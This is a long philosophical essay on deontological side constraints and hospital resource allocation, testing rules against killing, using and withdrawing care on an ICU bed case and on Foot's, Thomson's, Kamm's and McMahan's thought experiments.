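# Deontological side constraints and the hospital-resources case

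## Side constraints and the hospital case

Deontology is the view that morality forbids some acts and permits others for reasons other than how good their outcomes are. Philosophers usually contrast it with consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. The two views disagree when harming one person would spare several others an equal harm. A consequentialist would accept the smaller loss, but many deontologists think there are things nobody may do to a person even to prevent a greater loss. Critics reply that such a rule becomes absurd if people follow it whatever the consequences. They often set the argument in a hospital, where a bed, machine or nurse used for one patient is unavailable to others.

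### Rights as goals and rights as constraints

Consequentialists judge acts by the value of the states of affairs they produce. Utilitarianism, the most familiar version, measures this value by people's well-being and gives everyone's well-being equal weight. Other versions also count other things as good, such as a fair distribution or the keeping of duties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), a theory can count any number of things as good and still be consequentialist, if it holds that an act is right only when it produces the most good.

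Deontologists object that a theory that looks only at outcomes permits too much. In Transplant, the stock example, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, and such a theory seems to require this. Deontologists hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects. On the most familiar form of the view, a prohibition applies even when breaking it once would lead to fewer breaches of the same kind, so a person may not commit one murder to stop two.

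The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave this idea its standard name. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of a state that does little beyond protecting people from force, theft and fraud, Nozick distinguished two ways of building rights into a moral theory. The first treats respect for rights as a goal, so the best act is the one that leaves the fewest violations, with serious ones counting for more. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights". The second treats rights as side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations of those same limits.

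In Nozick's example, a mob is about to rampage and violate many people's rights, and someone could calm it by punishing a person he knows to be innocent. If rights are goals, he should do it, since one violation is fewer than many, but if they are side constraints, he may not. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) adds that weighing the innocent person's rights against those of the mob's victims already misses the point of a side constraint, which is to rule out that kind of trade-off.

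Lecture notes from Pomona College describe a sheriff in the same position, who must either execute one innocent person or let ten others die in a riot. On Nozick's view, a constraint forbids the sheriff from killing the innocent, but no constraint requires the sheriff to protect them from being killed, so the sheriff does not face a dilemma between two duties. The sheriff may still save the ten by any means that violates nobody's rights.

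A consequentialist might try to get the same result as side constraints by counting violated rights among the bad outcomes. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), showed why this works in some cases and fails in others. Suppose that Alfred has a headache and the only aspirin belongs to Bert, who refuses to give it up. Giving Alfred the aspirin might do more good than harm, yet it seems wrong. A consequentialist can agree by counting the violation of Bert's right as a bad outcome. Now suppose that a villain will kill five people unless you kill Charles. Five violations of the right not to be killed are worse than one, so counting violations favors killing Charles. Thomson thought it plain that you may not, and reported that most people agree. She offered no argument for this judgment, and noted that Nozick did not either, so the example gives readers who do not share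 it no reason to accept it.

### What the rule covers, and how firmly

Any rule against harming people depends on some account of what harming is. Doing and allowing is the distinction between causing a harm and failing to prevent it. Someone who holds a baby's head under water kills it, while someone who walks past a baby lying face down in a puddle lets it die. Letting the baby die may be just as shocking, but many deontologists place it under a different and usually weaker duty. Double effect is the doctrine that harm intended as a means or an end is harder to justify than harm foreseen as a side effect. A dispatcher who sends the only ambulance to a crash with five victims may foresee that a patient across town will die, but that death does nothing to help the five. The surgeon in Transplant, by contrast, needs the healthy patient's body to save the others. The two distinctions can classify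 the same case differently, because a person can let someone die on purpose or cause a death without meaning to. Some deontologists base their rules on the first distinction, some on the second, and some forbid only harm that a person both intends and causes.

Aggregation means adding up the claims or losses of different people to decide between groups. Utilitarians do this without restriction, so enough mild headaches could in principle outweigh a death. Limited aggregation is the view that claims may be added up only if each is serious enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. On this view, five lives can outweigh one life, but no number of headaches can.

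Deontologists also disagree about how firm constraints are. Absolutism is the view that a constraint holds whatever the consequences. Threshold deontology, sometimes called moderate deontology, is the view that a constraint gives way when enough is at stake. A threshold deontologist might forbid torturing one innocent person to save two others but allow it to save a thousand.

### One bed and seven patients

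An intensive-care unit has one free bed. Patient A has just arrived and will recover with 60 days in the bed but die with fewer. Six other people will fall ill over the same period, arriving one every ten days, the first just after A. Each of them will live with ten days in the bed and die without it. No other hospital can take any of the seven, and all of them would have similar lives afterwards. The unit can use the 60 days to save either A or the other six.

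Three versions of this base case keep the numbers the same and change what the doctors do. In the refusal version, they keep the bed for the six instead of giving it to A, and A dies of the illness that brought A to the hospital.

In the withdrawal version, A is already in the bed. The first of the six arrives within the hour, and the doctors remove A to make room. This is reallocation, which means taking a scarce treatment from a patient who still benefits from it and giving it to someone else.

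In the killing version, A is instead a healthy visitor who needs no bed. The bed alone will not cure the six, and the doctors can save them only by killing A, for example because the cure has to come from A's body.

The withdrawal version is a choice between one life and six only if the doctors act at once. After 20 days, A needs 40 more, two of the six have died, and reallocation could save the other four. After 50 days, A and the last of the six each need ten more days, so the choice is one against one. In general, if a doctor reallocates after *t* days, where *t* is a multiple of ten, (60 − *t*)/10 people are saved and A dies.

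A consequentialist who sets aside side effects, such as patients growing afraid of doctors, will reach the same verdict in all three versions because the number of deaths is the same. A deontologist's verdict may change from one version to the next. *Systemising triage*, an article on the guidelines that hospitals used in the COVID-19 pandemic, contrasts utilitarians, who may praise doctors for withdrawing one patient's life support to save more lives overall, with deontologists, who regard certain acts as wrong regardless of their effects. This leaves open whether withdrawing life support is one of those acts. A review of Fiona Woollard's *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) lists disconnecting someone from a respirator among the cases that are hard to classify as doing or allowing.

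The killing version also differs from Nozick's mob case because the mob's victims would suffer violations of their rights, whereas the six patients die of disease. Someone who treated the right not to be killed merely as a goal, and so tried to minimize killings, would therefore spare A too, since killing A means one killing and sparing A means none. To distinguish a constraint from a goal, we need a case in which the other deaths would also be killings, as with Thomson's villain.

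The base case is a simplified version of a family of cases and has no single author. Many of these cases come from the pandemic, when doctors feared that they would run out of ventilators. The closest published example is in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic* by Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020), where Alessandro, a 68-year-old doctor, needs a ventilator for four weeks and four other patients need it for one week each. The three philosophers wanted to spell out what a utilitarian would advise, without claiming that utilitarianism is the whole of ethics. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (2025) instead compares whole groups of patients and defends a policy that takes account of both chance of survival and time on the ventilator.

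| Source | What runs short | The choice | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | One bed | One patient for 60 days, or six for ten days each | 1 or 6 |
| Savulescu and colleagues | One ventilator | One patient for four weeks, or four for one week each | 1 or 4 |
| Savulescu and colleagues | Staff | A heart-lung machine that takes three staff per patient, or ventilators that take one | 1 or 3 |
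| *Collective Reflective Equilibrium* | Ventilators | Patients who need six weeks, or patients who need two | 1 or 3 |
| *Collective Reflective Equilibrium* | Ventilators | Ten patients with a 20% chance each, or ten with an 80% chance | 2 or 8 |

The published examples in the table are all about whom to treat, so they resemble the refusal version, while Transplant resembles the killing version. Two people arguing about "the hospital case" may therefore have quite different acts in mind.

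### The charge of absurdity

Critics of side constraints object by increasing the number of people who die. If A needs the bed for 60 days and each of the others needs it for ten, six people die for A's sake. If each needs one day, and one arrives every day, 60 die. If each needs an hour, the figure is 1,440. The number has no upper limit, so a rule that always protects A would let any number of people die for the sake of one. The critics conclude that nobody should accept such a rule.

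MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023), who defend utilitarianism, apply the same argument to Transplant in *The Rights Objection*. They imagine a procedure that kills a patient called Chuck and grows a million organs from his body, and then they raise the million to a billion. They think that at some point it becomes absurd to insist that the doctor must not kill Chuck. This is a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes a position by drawing an unacceptable conclusion from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in which torturing one innocent person is the only way to save ten, a thousand, or a million people from a hidden nuclear device.

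In the bed example, A asks for treatment, while Chuck asks only that nobody kill him. A reply to the critics may work for one case and fail for the other, so it helps to divide the charge into three questions.

A constraint against killing does not by itself entitle A to 60 days in the only bed. If refusing A the bed breaks no constraint, a deontologist can give it to the six, or to the 1,440, without making an exception. Anyone pressing the charge would then have to target some further rule, such as a right to treatment that A acquires on arrival. The constraint clearly covers the killing version. Whether it covers withdrawal is disputed, and much depends on whether the doctors who take A out of the bed cause A's death or allow it.

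Whether the rule ever gives way matters only for acts that it covers. The critics' argument from rising numbers applies directly to absolutists, who have to say that killing A is wrong even to save a billion people. Threshold deontologists can agree with the critics about the billion and still refuse to kill A for the six, but they then have to explain why the threshold lies where it does. Nozick left open whether side constraints may be violated to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror".

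If refusing the bed to A breaks no constraint, and refusing it to the six breaks none either, the choice between them must rest on something else. A consequentialist will count lives. *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* describes saving as many lives as possible in a shortage as a widely accepted principle, which utilitarians and their opponents support for different reasons. Some deontologists would instead toss a coin, or hold a lottery weighted by numbers, which would give A one chance in seven in the base case.

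The six are also still at home when A arrives. One can judge the choice *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or *ex post*, by what each person ends up suffering. At the moment of decision, A faces near-certain death without the bed. The six may feel well, and if nobody can yet tell who they will be, each member of the public has only a tiny risk of being one of them.

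## What the rule forbids in thought experiments about hospitals

The hospital cases in this debate began with the British philosopher Philippa Foot's article on abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), in which she examined what people may do when helping some means harming or neglecting others. Catholic moralists answered such questions with the doctrine of double effect. Foot had once found the arguments for it conclusive, but she now thought a different distinction explained our judgments better, and she used several short medical examples to show why.

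### Foot's drug, serum and gas

In the drug case, a patient will die unless doctors give him a massive dose of a scarce drug. As they are about to give it, five other patients arrive, each of whom could be saved with a fifth of the dose. Foot thought that the doctors should let the one patient die, but Elizabeth Anscombe, in a published reply, saw nothing wrong with treating him. Foot expected the same answer about a whole hospital ward, which the staff cannot spare for one dangerously ill person when ambulances bring in the victims of a multiple crash. The single bed in the base case raises the same problem.

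In the serum case, several dangerously ill people will live only if doctors kill someone and make a serum from the dead body. Killing would save more lives, just as withholding the drug did, yet most of us think the killing is wrong. The doctrine of double effect may explain the difference. Doctors who withhold the drug foresee a death that is of no use to them, while doctors who make the serum aim at a death because they need the body.

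Foot objected to this explanation with the gas case. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a certain gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom the staff cannot move. The sixth patient's death does nothing to help the five, so it is a side effect, like the death in the drug case. Double effect alone would therefore require treating the two cases alike. Foot thought they plainly differ, and she supposed that the sixth patient's relatives would win if they sued.

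Foot explained the difference by distinguishing negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, for example by killing or robbing them, from positive duties, which are duties to help. She extended the second term to cover acts of charity. Negative duties are generally stricter. Even parents, whose duty to feed their children is about as strict as a positive duty can be, may not commit murder to get the food.

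In the drug case, both duties are positive, since the doctors are choosing whom to help, and Foot thought that they should help the larger number. In the serum and gas cases, the doctors would have to injure one person to help others, and the stricter, negative duty forbids it. Foot also described the driver of a runaway tram who can steer only from a track with five workmen onto a track with one. He will kill someone whatever he does, so both of his duties are negative, and he should do the least injury he can.

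### Transplant and the trolley

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, described Transplant in more detail. Two of the surgeon's five patients need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and the fifth needs a heart. A young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks for his organs, and he declines. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon must not operate anyway. Foot's answer fits this judgment, since operating would kill one person, while not operating would let five die.

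Thomson then altered the tram case. The driver has fainted, and a passer-by is standing next to a switch that would send the tram onto the side track. Unlike the driver, who would run five people over by doing nothing, the passer-by would only fail to save them. The passer-by therefore faces the same choice as the surgeon, between killing one person and letting five die. If killing one were always worse than letting five die, the passer-by would have to leave the switch alone. Thomson thought the passer-by may throw it, so she concluded that the difference between killing and letting die cannot by itself explain why the surgeon must not operate.

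Foot's advice to do the least injury also faces a problem. Suppose the surgeon made the five patients ill by carelessly giving them a harmful chemical. If they die, he will have killed them, so cutting up the young man would reduce the number of people he kills from five to one. Thomson thought he still may not do it. By the same reasoning, a hospital that had infected the six patients in the base case could not kill A to save them. Thomson suggested repairing the advice by comparing only the acts open to someone now. The surgeon's careless act is in the past, so his present choice is between killing one person and letting five die.

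The philosopher Frances Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, describes a case that this repair does not handle. A driver is about to run down five people and can stop the trolley only by pressing a button that topples a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Both options are killings, and both are open to the driver now. Kamm thinks the driver must not press the button, although doing so would reduce the number of people he kills. So someone who will otherwise kill five may kill one instead in some ways but not in others.

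### Killing a person and using a person

Deontologists have two main accounts of what is wrong in Transplant. On the killing account, the surgeon would cause a death by his own act. On the use account, he would treat the young man as a tool for saving other people.

The use account goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never use people merely as means. The word "merely" matters because customers use waiters without wronging them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes an account on which you use someone if you intentionally do something to or with them for some purpose and intend their presence or participation to help you achieve it. Kleingeld (2020), in *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*, defends a definition on which you use someone *merely* as a means if you do not, as a matter of principle, make using them conditional on their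 actual consent. A surgeon who goes ahead after the young man has refused clearly does not make using him conditional on his consent.

Thomson offered a quick test of whether one person is being used to save five others. If the one vanished just before anyone acted and the five could still survive, nobody is using the one to save them. The surgeon could not save his patients without the young man, but the hospital could still make the gas that saves the five if the sixth patient were gone.

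| Case | Does the agent kill the one? | Does the agent use the one? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | No | No | Foot: let the one die |
| Serum | Yes | Yes | Foot: wrong |
| Gas | Yes | No | Foot and Thomson: wrong |
| Transplant | Yes | Yes | Thomson: wrong |
| Passer-by at the switch | Yes | No | Thomson in 1985: permissible |

The gas case favors the killing account over the ban on use. The hospital would kill the sixth patient without using him, so a ban on use does not explain why it must not make the gas. A Kantian can reply that Kant never thought an act was right just because it used nobody, so some other rule may forbid the gas. But the obvious rule to add, one against causing deaths as a side effect, would also forbid the passer-by from throwing the switch.

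The switch case supports the use account, since the passer-by does not need the workman on the side track. Thomson did not adopt that account, partly because of the gas case and partly because of a variant called Loop. In Loop, the side track curves back toward the five, and only the workman's heavy body keeps the trolley from reaching them. The passer-by now needs the workman, yet Thomson doubted that an extra piece of track could make throwing the switch wrong. Kleingeld answers that whether you use someone depends on your own reasoning, not on what the rescue requires. Even in Loop, a passer-by who plans only to get the trolley away from the five might not be using the workman.

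The gas and switch cases have the same entries in the table but opposite verdicts, so anyone who accepts both verdicts needs a further distinction. Thomson proposed that we may take something that already threatens five people and make it threaten one instead, as long as we do not violate an important right of that person in the process. On her view, if lethal fumes from the building next door are drifting toward a room with five patients, we may deflect them toward a room with one. But if a ceiling is about to fall on the five and the machine that would hold it up gives off lethal fumes, we may not run the machine, because it would create a new threat to the one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some deontologists explain the distinction differently, denying that someone who merely redirects an existing threat causes the resulting death.

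Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why redirecting a threat should be special. Nye (2014), in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, argues that it is not. He imagines a switch that removes a section of track in front of a trolley, so that it swerves away from the five. The same section drops into place on another line and carries a second trolley into the one. This seems no worse than turning a single trolley. Now suppose that the switch removes one section of track and puts a different section in front of the second trolley. Nothing is being redirected any more, but it would be strange to judge the switch differently just because it uses a second section of track. Nye makes eleven such changes, each of which he thinks irrelevant, and ends up at Transplant. He concludes that we must either give up the constraint against harming or apply it to the trolley too.

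Thomson later came to think that the passer-by may not throw the switch. Kamm reports the argument, which Thomson published in 2008. Suppose the passer-by could also turn the trolley onto himself. He need not, since nobody has a duty to die for five strangers. But Thomson argued that if he is unwilling to sacrifice himself, he may not sacrifice the workman, and that this holds even when he cannot sacrifice himself. If she was right, the gas and switch cases no longer conflict, and the killing account fits every case in the table.

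Kamm disagrees, because we may sometimes impose costs that we need not volunteer to bear. If you have a life preserver that you do not need, you may throw it to five drowning people and let a sixth drown, although you need not drown yourself to save the five. Similarly, if nobody could impose a loss that they would not accept themselves, a doctor who would not give up a bed could not refuse one to A. Thomson could limit her principle to killing, but then her argument would depend on the difference between killing and letting die.

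### The base case and the narrow reach of the rule

In the refusal version, A arrives with an illness, and the doctors keep the bed for the six. On Foot's analysis, allowing requires a course of events already under way that someone could stop but does not, and A's illness fits that description. The doctors are choosing whom to help, as in the drug case. They are not using A either, because the six would have had the bed if A had never come, and so neither account forbids the refusal.

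Both accounts forbid the killing version, because the doctors would cause A's death and need A's body for the cure. Thomson's exemption does not apply, because the doctors cannot turn the disease that threatens the six onto A. If the cure instead comes from a machine that leaks lethal fumes into A's room, the accounts differ again, and only the killing account forbids the doctors to run the machine.

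Whether the doctors may refuse A the bed depends on why they refuse. Foot imagined someone who decides not to feed a beggar because medical researchers need bodies. Although the beggar is only being allowed to die, Foot thought we would probably count this as breaching a negative duty. If the doctors withheld the bed because they wanted A to die and leave them organs for the six, they could not defend themselves by pointing out that they had done nothing to A.

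Deontologists who hold either account can first reply to the charge of absurdity that neither a constraint against killing A nor one against using A requires treating A no matter what must be given up. The critics are right that doing so would be absurd.

The narrow rule still forbids the option with the fewest deaths in some cases. In an example of Nye's, seven children are about to suffer organ failure, and a doctor with the only preventive drugs can reach either a group of five or a group of two. The doctor could give the drugs to the five and let the two die. Alternatively, the doctor could give the drugs to the two and then kill a healthy child for organs to save the five, so that only one child dies. Nye thinks that anyone who accepts a constraint against harming should choose the first option, and that it is a perfectly good justification to say that the second would have involved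 killing a child.

The reply does not help with the killing version. Foot did not claim that injuring one person to help others is wrong whatever the balance of good and evil, and she remarked that what we would do when "a great many people were involved" is another matter. Her distinction is therefore compatible with a threshold.

It is also unsettled whether the rule forbids withdrawing care, because doctors who take A out of the bed remove something that was holding the illness back. Foot's ward example does not settle this, since she did not say whether the dangerously ill person was already receiving the care. A patient may also have claims that go beyond the right not to be killed. In one of Thomson's cases, a mayor guarantees that no trolley will ever run on a disused track, and a convalescent has lunch there because of the guarantee. Thomson thought the mayor plainly may not then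 turn a trolley onto that track, even to save five, though some people disagreed. If a hospital has promised A the bed, A might claim a similar right, though the hospital would be failing to give A something, while the mayor would be killing someone.

### What the cases can and cannot establish

Kamm compares such cases to scientific experiments. The cases are artificial on purpose, so that two theories give different verdicts and we can see which verdict seems right. A case can be good evidence against a general claim. If making the gas is wrong and withholding the drug is not, then the difference between intending and foreseeing a death does not explain all our judgments about hospitals. But the case is evidence only for people who share that judgment. Someone who thinks the hospital may make the gas can keep double effect and reject Foot's objection.

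Foot and Thomson both made modest claims for their thought experiments. In the collection *The Trolley Problem*, Hallvard Lillehammer describes Foot's examples as imperfect analogies and notes that she said she was arguing for no general conclusion. He also quotes a 1976 article in which Thomson warned that nobody can apply the distinction between killing and letting die "in any mechanical way" to scarce medical resources. Kleingeld notes that critics fault trolley cases for leaving out the uncertainty of real decisions. Foot saw that uncertainty could affect the comparison between cases. A workman on the track might find a foothold and survive, for example, but someone whose plan requires a death has to make sure of it. Still, she thought medical outcomes are sometimes certain enough for the simplified cases to be fair.

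A principle may match our judgments and still be wrong. Nye points out that somebody can construct a theory to fit any pattern of judgments, however prejudiced. A racist could do this and conclude that skin color matters morally. A principle therefore has to be plausible in its own right once we clearly understand it.

Baumann (2020), in *Trolleys, Transplants and Inequality*, proposes that two kinds of equality explain why we may turn the trolley but may not take a healthy young man's organs to save five patients. Role-equality holds when the people could swap places without changing the choice. Any of the six people on the tracks could have been the one on the side track, but a healthy man could not have been one of the surgeon's dying patients. Risk-equality holds when both sides face the same possible gains and losses. In the trolley case, whoever the trolley hits ends up worse off and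 everyone else stays as they were. In Transplant, the five patients can get better, while the young man can only get worse or stay the same.

On Baumann's principle, we may harm the smaller number if both equalities hold and may not if neither does. If only one holds, the case is borderline. The principle gives the usual verdicts on the trolley and Transplant cases, and many people value equality for other reasons.

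Thomson's falling ceiling case is a problem for Baumann's principle. Running a machine would save five patients from the ceiling but fill a sixth patient's room with lethal fumes. All six are convalescing, and any of them could have been in any of the rooms. If we run the machine, the five stay as they were and the one dies, and if we do not, the one stays as he was and the five die. Both equalities hold, exactly as in the trolley case, so Baumann's principle implies that we may run the machine. Thomson thought it plain that we may not. Baumann considers a similar objection, in which someone kills a healthy person for lung tissue that will protect five others from a toxic gas. He replies that if the case is altered so that both equalities hold, killing the one is permissible, since how the death comes about does not matter morally.

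The drug case raises a different problem. The patients face the same risks, but a patient who needs the whole dose could not swap places with one who needs a fifth of it, so only one of the equalities holds. The principle would make the case borderline, although Foot found it clear. Baumann says he is leaving aside the distribution of benefits, and he may not want to apply the principle to scarce drugs or beds at all. He aims at reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and judgments to each other until they fit. People who start confident about different cases may end up with different principles.

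## Whether taking a patient off a machine counts as killing

In the withdrawal version of the base case, A is already in the bed, and the doctors remove A to make room for the first of the six. They are not using A, because the six would recover just as well if A had vanished. So if a side constraint protects A, it has to be the constraint against killing, which applies only if taking a patient off life support counts as killing. Removing A resembles killing because A dies as a result of something the doctors do, but it also resembles refusing treatment because A dies of an illness they did not cause.

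The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* calls such acts "safety net" cases, after the example of someone who removes a net from beneath a falling person. Warren Quinn and Jonathan Bennett counted all of them as doing harm, because the victim dies as a result of something the agent does. Samuel Rickless counts them as allowing harm. Many readers find the same view in Foot, who called the removal of an obstacle "enabling" and classed it as a kind of allowing. Rickless describes a doctor who has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive who will die without it. The doctor unplugs the first patient to save the five. This is the withdrawal version with slightly different numbers, and at first sight it looks like letting someone die.

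### When the remover supplied the protection

In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), the philosopher Jeff McMahan described pairs of cases that pose problems for both of these answers. Suppose someone jumps from a burning building and a firefighter sets up a net below. If the jumper's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy kills the jumper, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two people at another building, the firefighter seems only to let the jumper die. Similarly, an enemy who sneaks into a hospital and switches off a patient's respirator kills the patient, while a doctor who switches it off with official approval seems to let the patient die.

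On McMahan's account, someone who removes a protection merely allows a death if they supplied the protection and it either was not yet working or still needed something from them. The firefighter's net meets the second condition because it has not caught anyone yet, even though it stands by itself. The intensive-care bed is already keeping A alive, but it meets the condition because the hospital has to go on staffing and running it.

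Kamm, in *Action, Omission, and the Stringency of Duties* (1994), explains why it should matter who supplied the protection. On her view, other people have a stronger duty not to interfere with what you have independently of them than to give you more than you would have without their help. A provider who stops helping takes away only what the help was giving, so the baseline for judging the provider is the patient's condition before the help began. An intruder takes away something the intruder never gave, so the baseline is the patient's condition on the machine. Removing a defense against death is therefore a killing if the victim did not depend on the remover for it, and a letting die if the victim did.

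This does not mean that doctors may kill any patient they have treated. A doctor who stabs a patient on life support is the original cause of the death and so kills the patient. If A could live for a week without the bed, a doctor who ended A's life during that week would take away time that the bed had not provided.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology gives two conditions for disconnecting a patient to count as allowing a death. The act must only remove a defense against death, and it must return the patient to a morally appropriate baseline. Both conditions hold if the medical staff who disconnect the patient also connected them, and could justifiably have given the equipment to someone else had they known then what they know now. In the base case, if the doctors had known about the six before admitting A, they could justifiably have kept the bed for the six,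 assuming that Foot was right about the drug case. The withdrawal version then gets the same answer as the refusal version. Someone who thinks that A deserved at least a coin toss on admission would deny that the second condition holds.

### Changing who removes the machine and who owns it

Suppose the daughter of one of the six slips into the unit and moves A out of the bed. She has the same aim as the doctors, but she had no part in A's care, so on the baseline account she kills A. If a nurse on a later shift does it on the hospital's orders, the nurse lets A die, since Kamm treats the staff of a hospital as parts of one agent. This holds even if A dies of a new infection picked up after leaving the machine. Kamm thinks an outside official who has a right to end A's treatment, but had no part in providing it, kills A permissibly.

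Rickless would say that even the daughter only lets A die. He thinks we see the enemy with the net as a killer because of the enemy's malice, and that a passer-by who moved the net from under one person to save five would merely allow the one to die. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* answers with two cases in which the motive is the same. A man needs a net to save his wife, who is trapped in another burning building. If he moves his own net from under a falling person, he merely refuses to let that person go on using it. If the net belongs to the falling person, he wrongly does harm to that person by taking it.

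In the base case, this pair suggests that the doctors may take back the hospital's machine but may not take one that A brought from home. Something like the second case could happen in a pandemic. *Against Personal Ventilator Reallocation* considers a plan for desperate hospitals to requisition ventilators from long-term care facilities, perhaps including machines that residents are using. A hospital that took a ventilator from a resident would be removing a protection it had never supplied, so on McMahan's and Kamm's accounts it would be killing the resident if the resident died as a result.

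McMahan's critics have mainly targeted his appeal to ownership. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) points out that he counts aid as still in progress when it uses resources that "properly belong" to the provider, meaning resources the provider may permissibly use. The paper suggests that McMahan may classify some withdrawals as letting die because they are permissible. If so, it is circular to say that they are permissible because they are cases of letting die. This matters for A because A and the six disagree about who has the better claim to the bed, and a definition that assumes the hospital may take it back settles that dispute in advance.

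Kamm can avoid the circle because she defines dependence causally. A depends on the hospital if the hospital is keeping A alive, whatever rights anyone has. But her definition doesn't settle whether stopping aid is wrong. She accepts that someone who has a duty to save a life, starts to save it and then stops has let the victim die and has still acted wrongly.

The two critics propose that you let something happen only if it would have happened had you made no decision at all. If the doctors made no decision, A would stay in the bed and live, so by removing A they cause A's death, although it is the illness that kills A. The critics support their definition with an example in which killing is not thought worse than letting die. Someone who has been keeping a fire going in a shelter walks out into a blizzard. He was providing the warmth himself, yet he clearly does not just let himself die.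 They also note that McMahan's account has the odd implication that an owner who empties his aquarium lets his own fish die but kills a fish that has slipped in from the sea.

They do not conclude that removing A is wrong. They think it absurd to forbid doctors to withdraw aid that the doctors were free not to give, and they reject the idea that killing is harder to justify than letting die. In one of their cases, a machine supplies a drug to which a patient's body has adapted. The patient will inevitably fall into a final coma soon, and switching off the machine would cause death from shock at the moment when the coma would have begun. Switching it off introduces a new cause of death and is therefore a killing, yet it seems permissible. The example is good evidence that killing is not always harder to justify than letting die, but it is weak evidence about A, who would lose decades of conscious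 life, while the patient on the drug loses none. Kamm also has a reply, since she agrees that a withdrawal can be a killing, for example when the unplugging itself stops the heart, but gives it practically the same moral weight as letting die if the patient depended on the person who did it.

This dispute may be partly about words. The standard view is that doctors who withdraw treatment merely allow a death. In *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, Bronner (2018) argues that "killing" can be understood in two ways, and that the usual criticisms of the standard view fail on one of them. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland instead put the removal of barriers in a separate category, enabling harm. They hold that people must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. On their view, A has more protection in the bed than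 at the door, but less than the healthy visitor in the killing version.

On the baseline account, whether A still benefits from the machine does not affect whether removing A counts as killing. A patient who is sure to recover and a patient who is almost sure to die both lose only what the hospital was supplying. But a patient who benefits more loses more, so the removal is harder to justify. In the discussions described in *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation*, members of the public generally accepted taking a ventilator from a patient who was not significantly improving if it might save someone else, though some rejected reallocation entirely. A's case is harder because A will certainly recover if the doctors leave A in the bed.

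### Whether stopping is worse than not starting

Another argument for removing A does not depend on a definition of killing. Cameron, Savulescu and Wilkinson (2020), in *Is withdrawing treatment really more problematic than withholding treatment?*, argue that there is no ethically relevant difference between withdrawing treatment and withholding it (never starting it). They imagine John, who is 75 and has spent two weeks on a ventilator, with a chance of survival below 10%. Donald, who is 73, arrives with the same poor chance, and the hospital turns him away because it expects a shortage. If the criterion excludes Donald, they argue, it should exclude John too, since the only difference is that John is already on a ventilator. Days later, all the ventilators are in use when Arthur arrives. He is 55, has a better than even chance and needs a ventilator for about a week. On their view, coming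 first gives John no stronger claim, and even strict equality would call for a coin toss between him and Arthur.

Cameron and colleagues' best argument is about what doctors will do if they believe that stopping treatment is worse than not starting it. Doctors who fear that they cannot take a patient off a ventilator will hesitate to start one, and will hold machines back for patients who may never come. The paper compares a unit that runs at 100% of capacity and sometimes withdraws treatment with one that runs at 80% and never does. If each unit has ten machines, the second leaves two idle while people like Donald die. If doctors may withdraw treatment, John and Donald can both have a ventilator, and one of them loses it only if someone like Arthur needs it.

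This argument can also appeal to people who do not count lives, because Donald is better off with a ventilator that he may lose than with none. But the percentages are illustrative, and the argument assumes that doctors will respond to a ban on withdrawal by turning patients away. If they admitted patients in order of arrival instead, no machine would stand idle, although Arthur would die.

A narrower permission to stop treatment might also remove much of the fear. Sulmasy and Maldonado, in *Rebuttal From Drs Sulmasy and Maldonado* (2021), oppose taking ventilators from patients to give them to others, but they accept time-limited trials, in which doctors treat a patient for a set period and then review whether the treatment is working. John might come off the ventilator after such a trial, while A would stay in the bed because A's treatment is working.

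The claim that withholding and withdrawing are equivalent does not by itself support saving the six. If removing A is as bad as many people feel it is, equivalence implies that refusing A the bed would have been just as bad. To conclude that the doctors may remove A, we need a separate reason to think refusing A would have been permissible. Foot's judgment about the drug case would provide one.

*On the ethics of withholding and withdrawing medical treatment* sets out the possible objection that a doctor who never starts ventilation refrains from intervening, while a doctor who turns off the ventilator causes the death. But if that makes the second doctor a killer, the firefighter who moves the net seems to be a killer too. Official bodies also disagree. According to *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice*, British recommendations recognize no ethically significant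 difference between withholding and withdrawing treatment, while the German Ethics Council is more reserved about withdrawing it.

### The claim of the patient in the bed

Someone can think that A should keep the bed without thinking that removing A is killing. Kamm allows that letting someone die can be wrong when there was a duty to save them, and the hospital may have taken on such a duty when it admitted A. This also answers the point about arriving first. A's claim would come from the hospital's decision to admit A, and Donald, whom the hospital turned away, has no such claim. Similarly, some people who rejected reallocation in the public discussions found it unfair to take a ventilator from someone who had already met the criteria for getting one.

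The duty might rest on a promise. If the doctors told A that the bed was A's until recovery, they would break their word by taking it back. But hospitals can avoid making such promises. According to pandemic guidance quoted by the bioethics news site BioEdge, doctors who take a scarce treatment from one patient to save others are not killing that patient and do not need consent, but they should have told the patient on admission that this might happen.

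A might also have relied on the hospital. Suppose another hospital would have taken A on the first day but has since filled up. If the doctors now remove A, they leave A worse off than if they had never helped, which on Kamm's principle gives A a stronger complaint. The base case rules this out, because no other hospital can take any of the seven.

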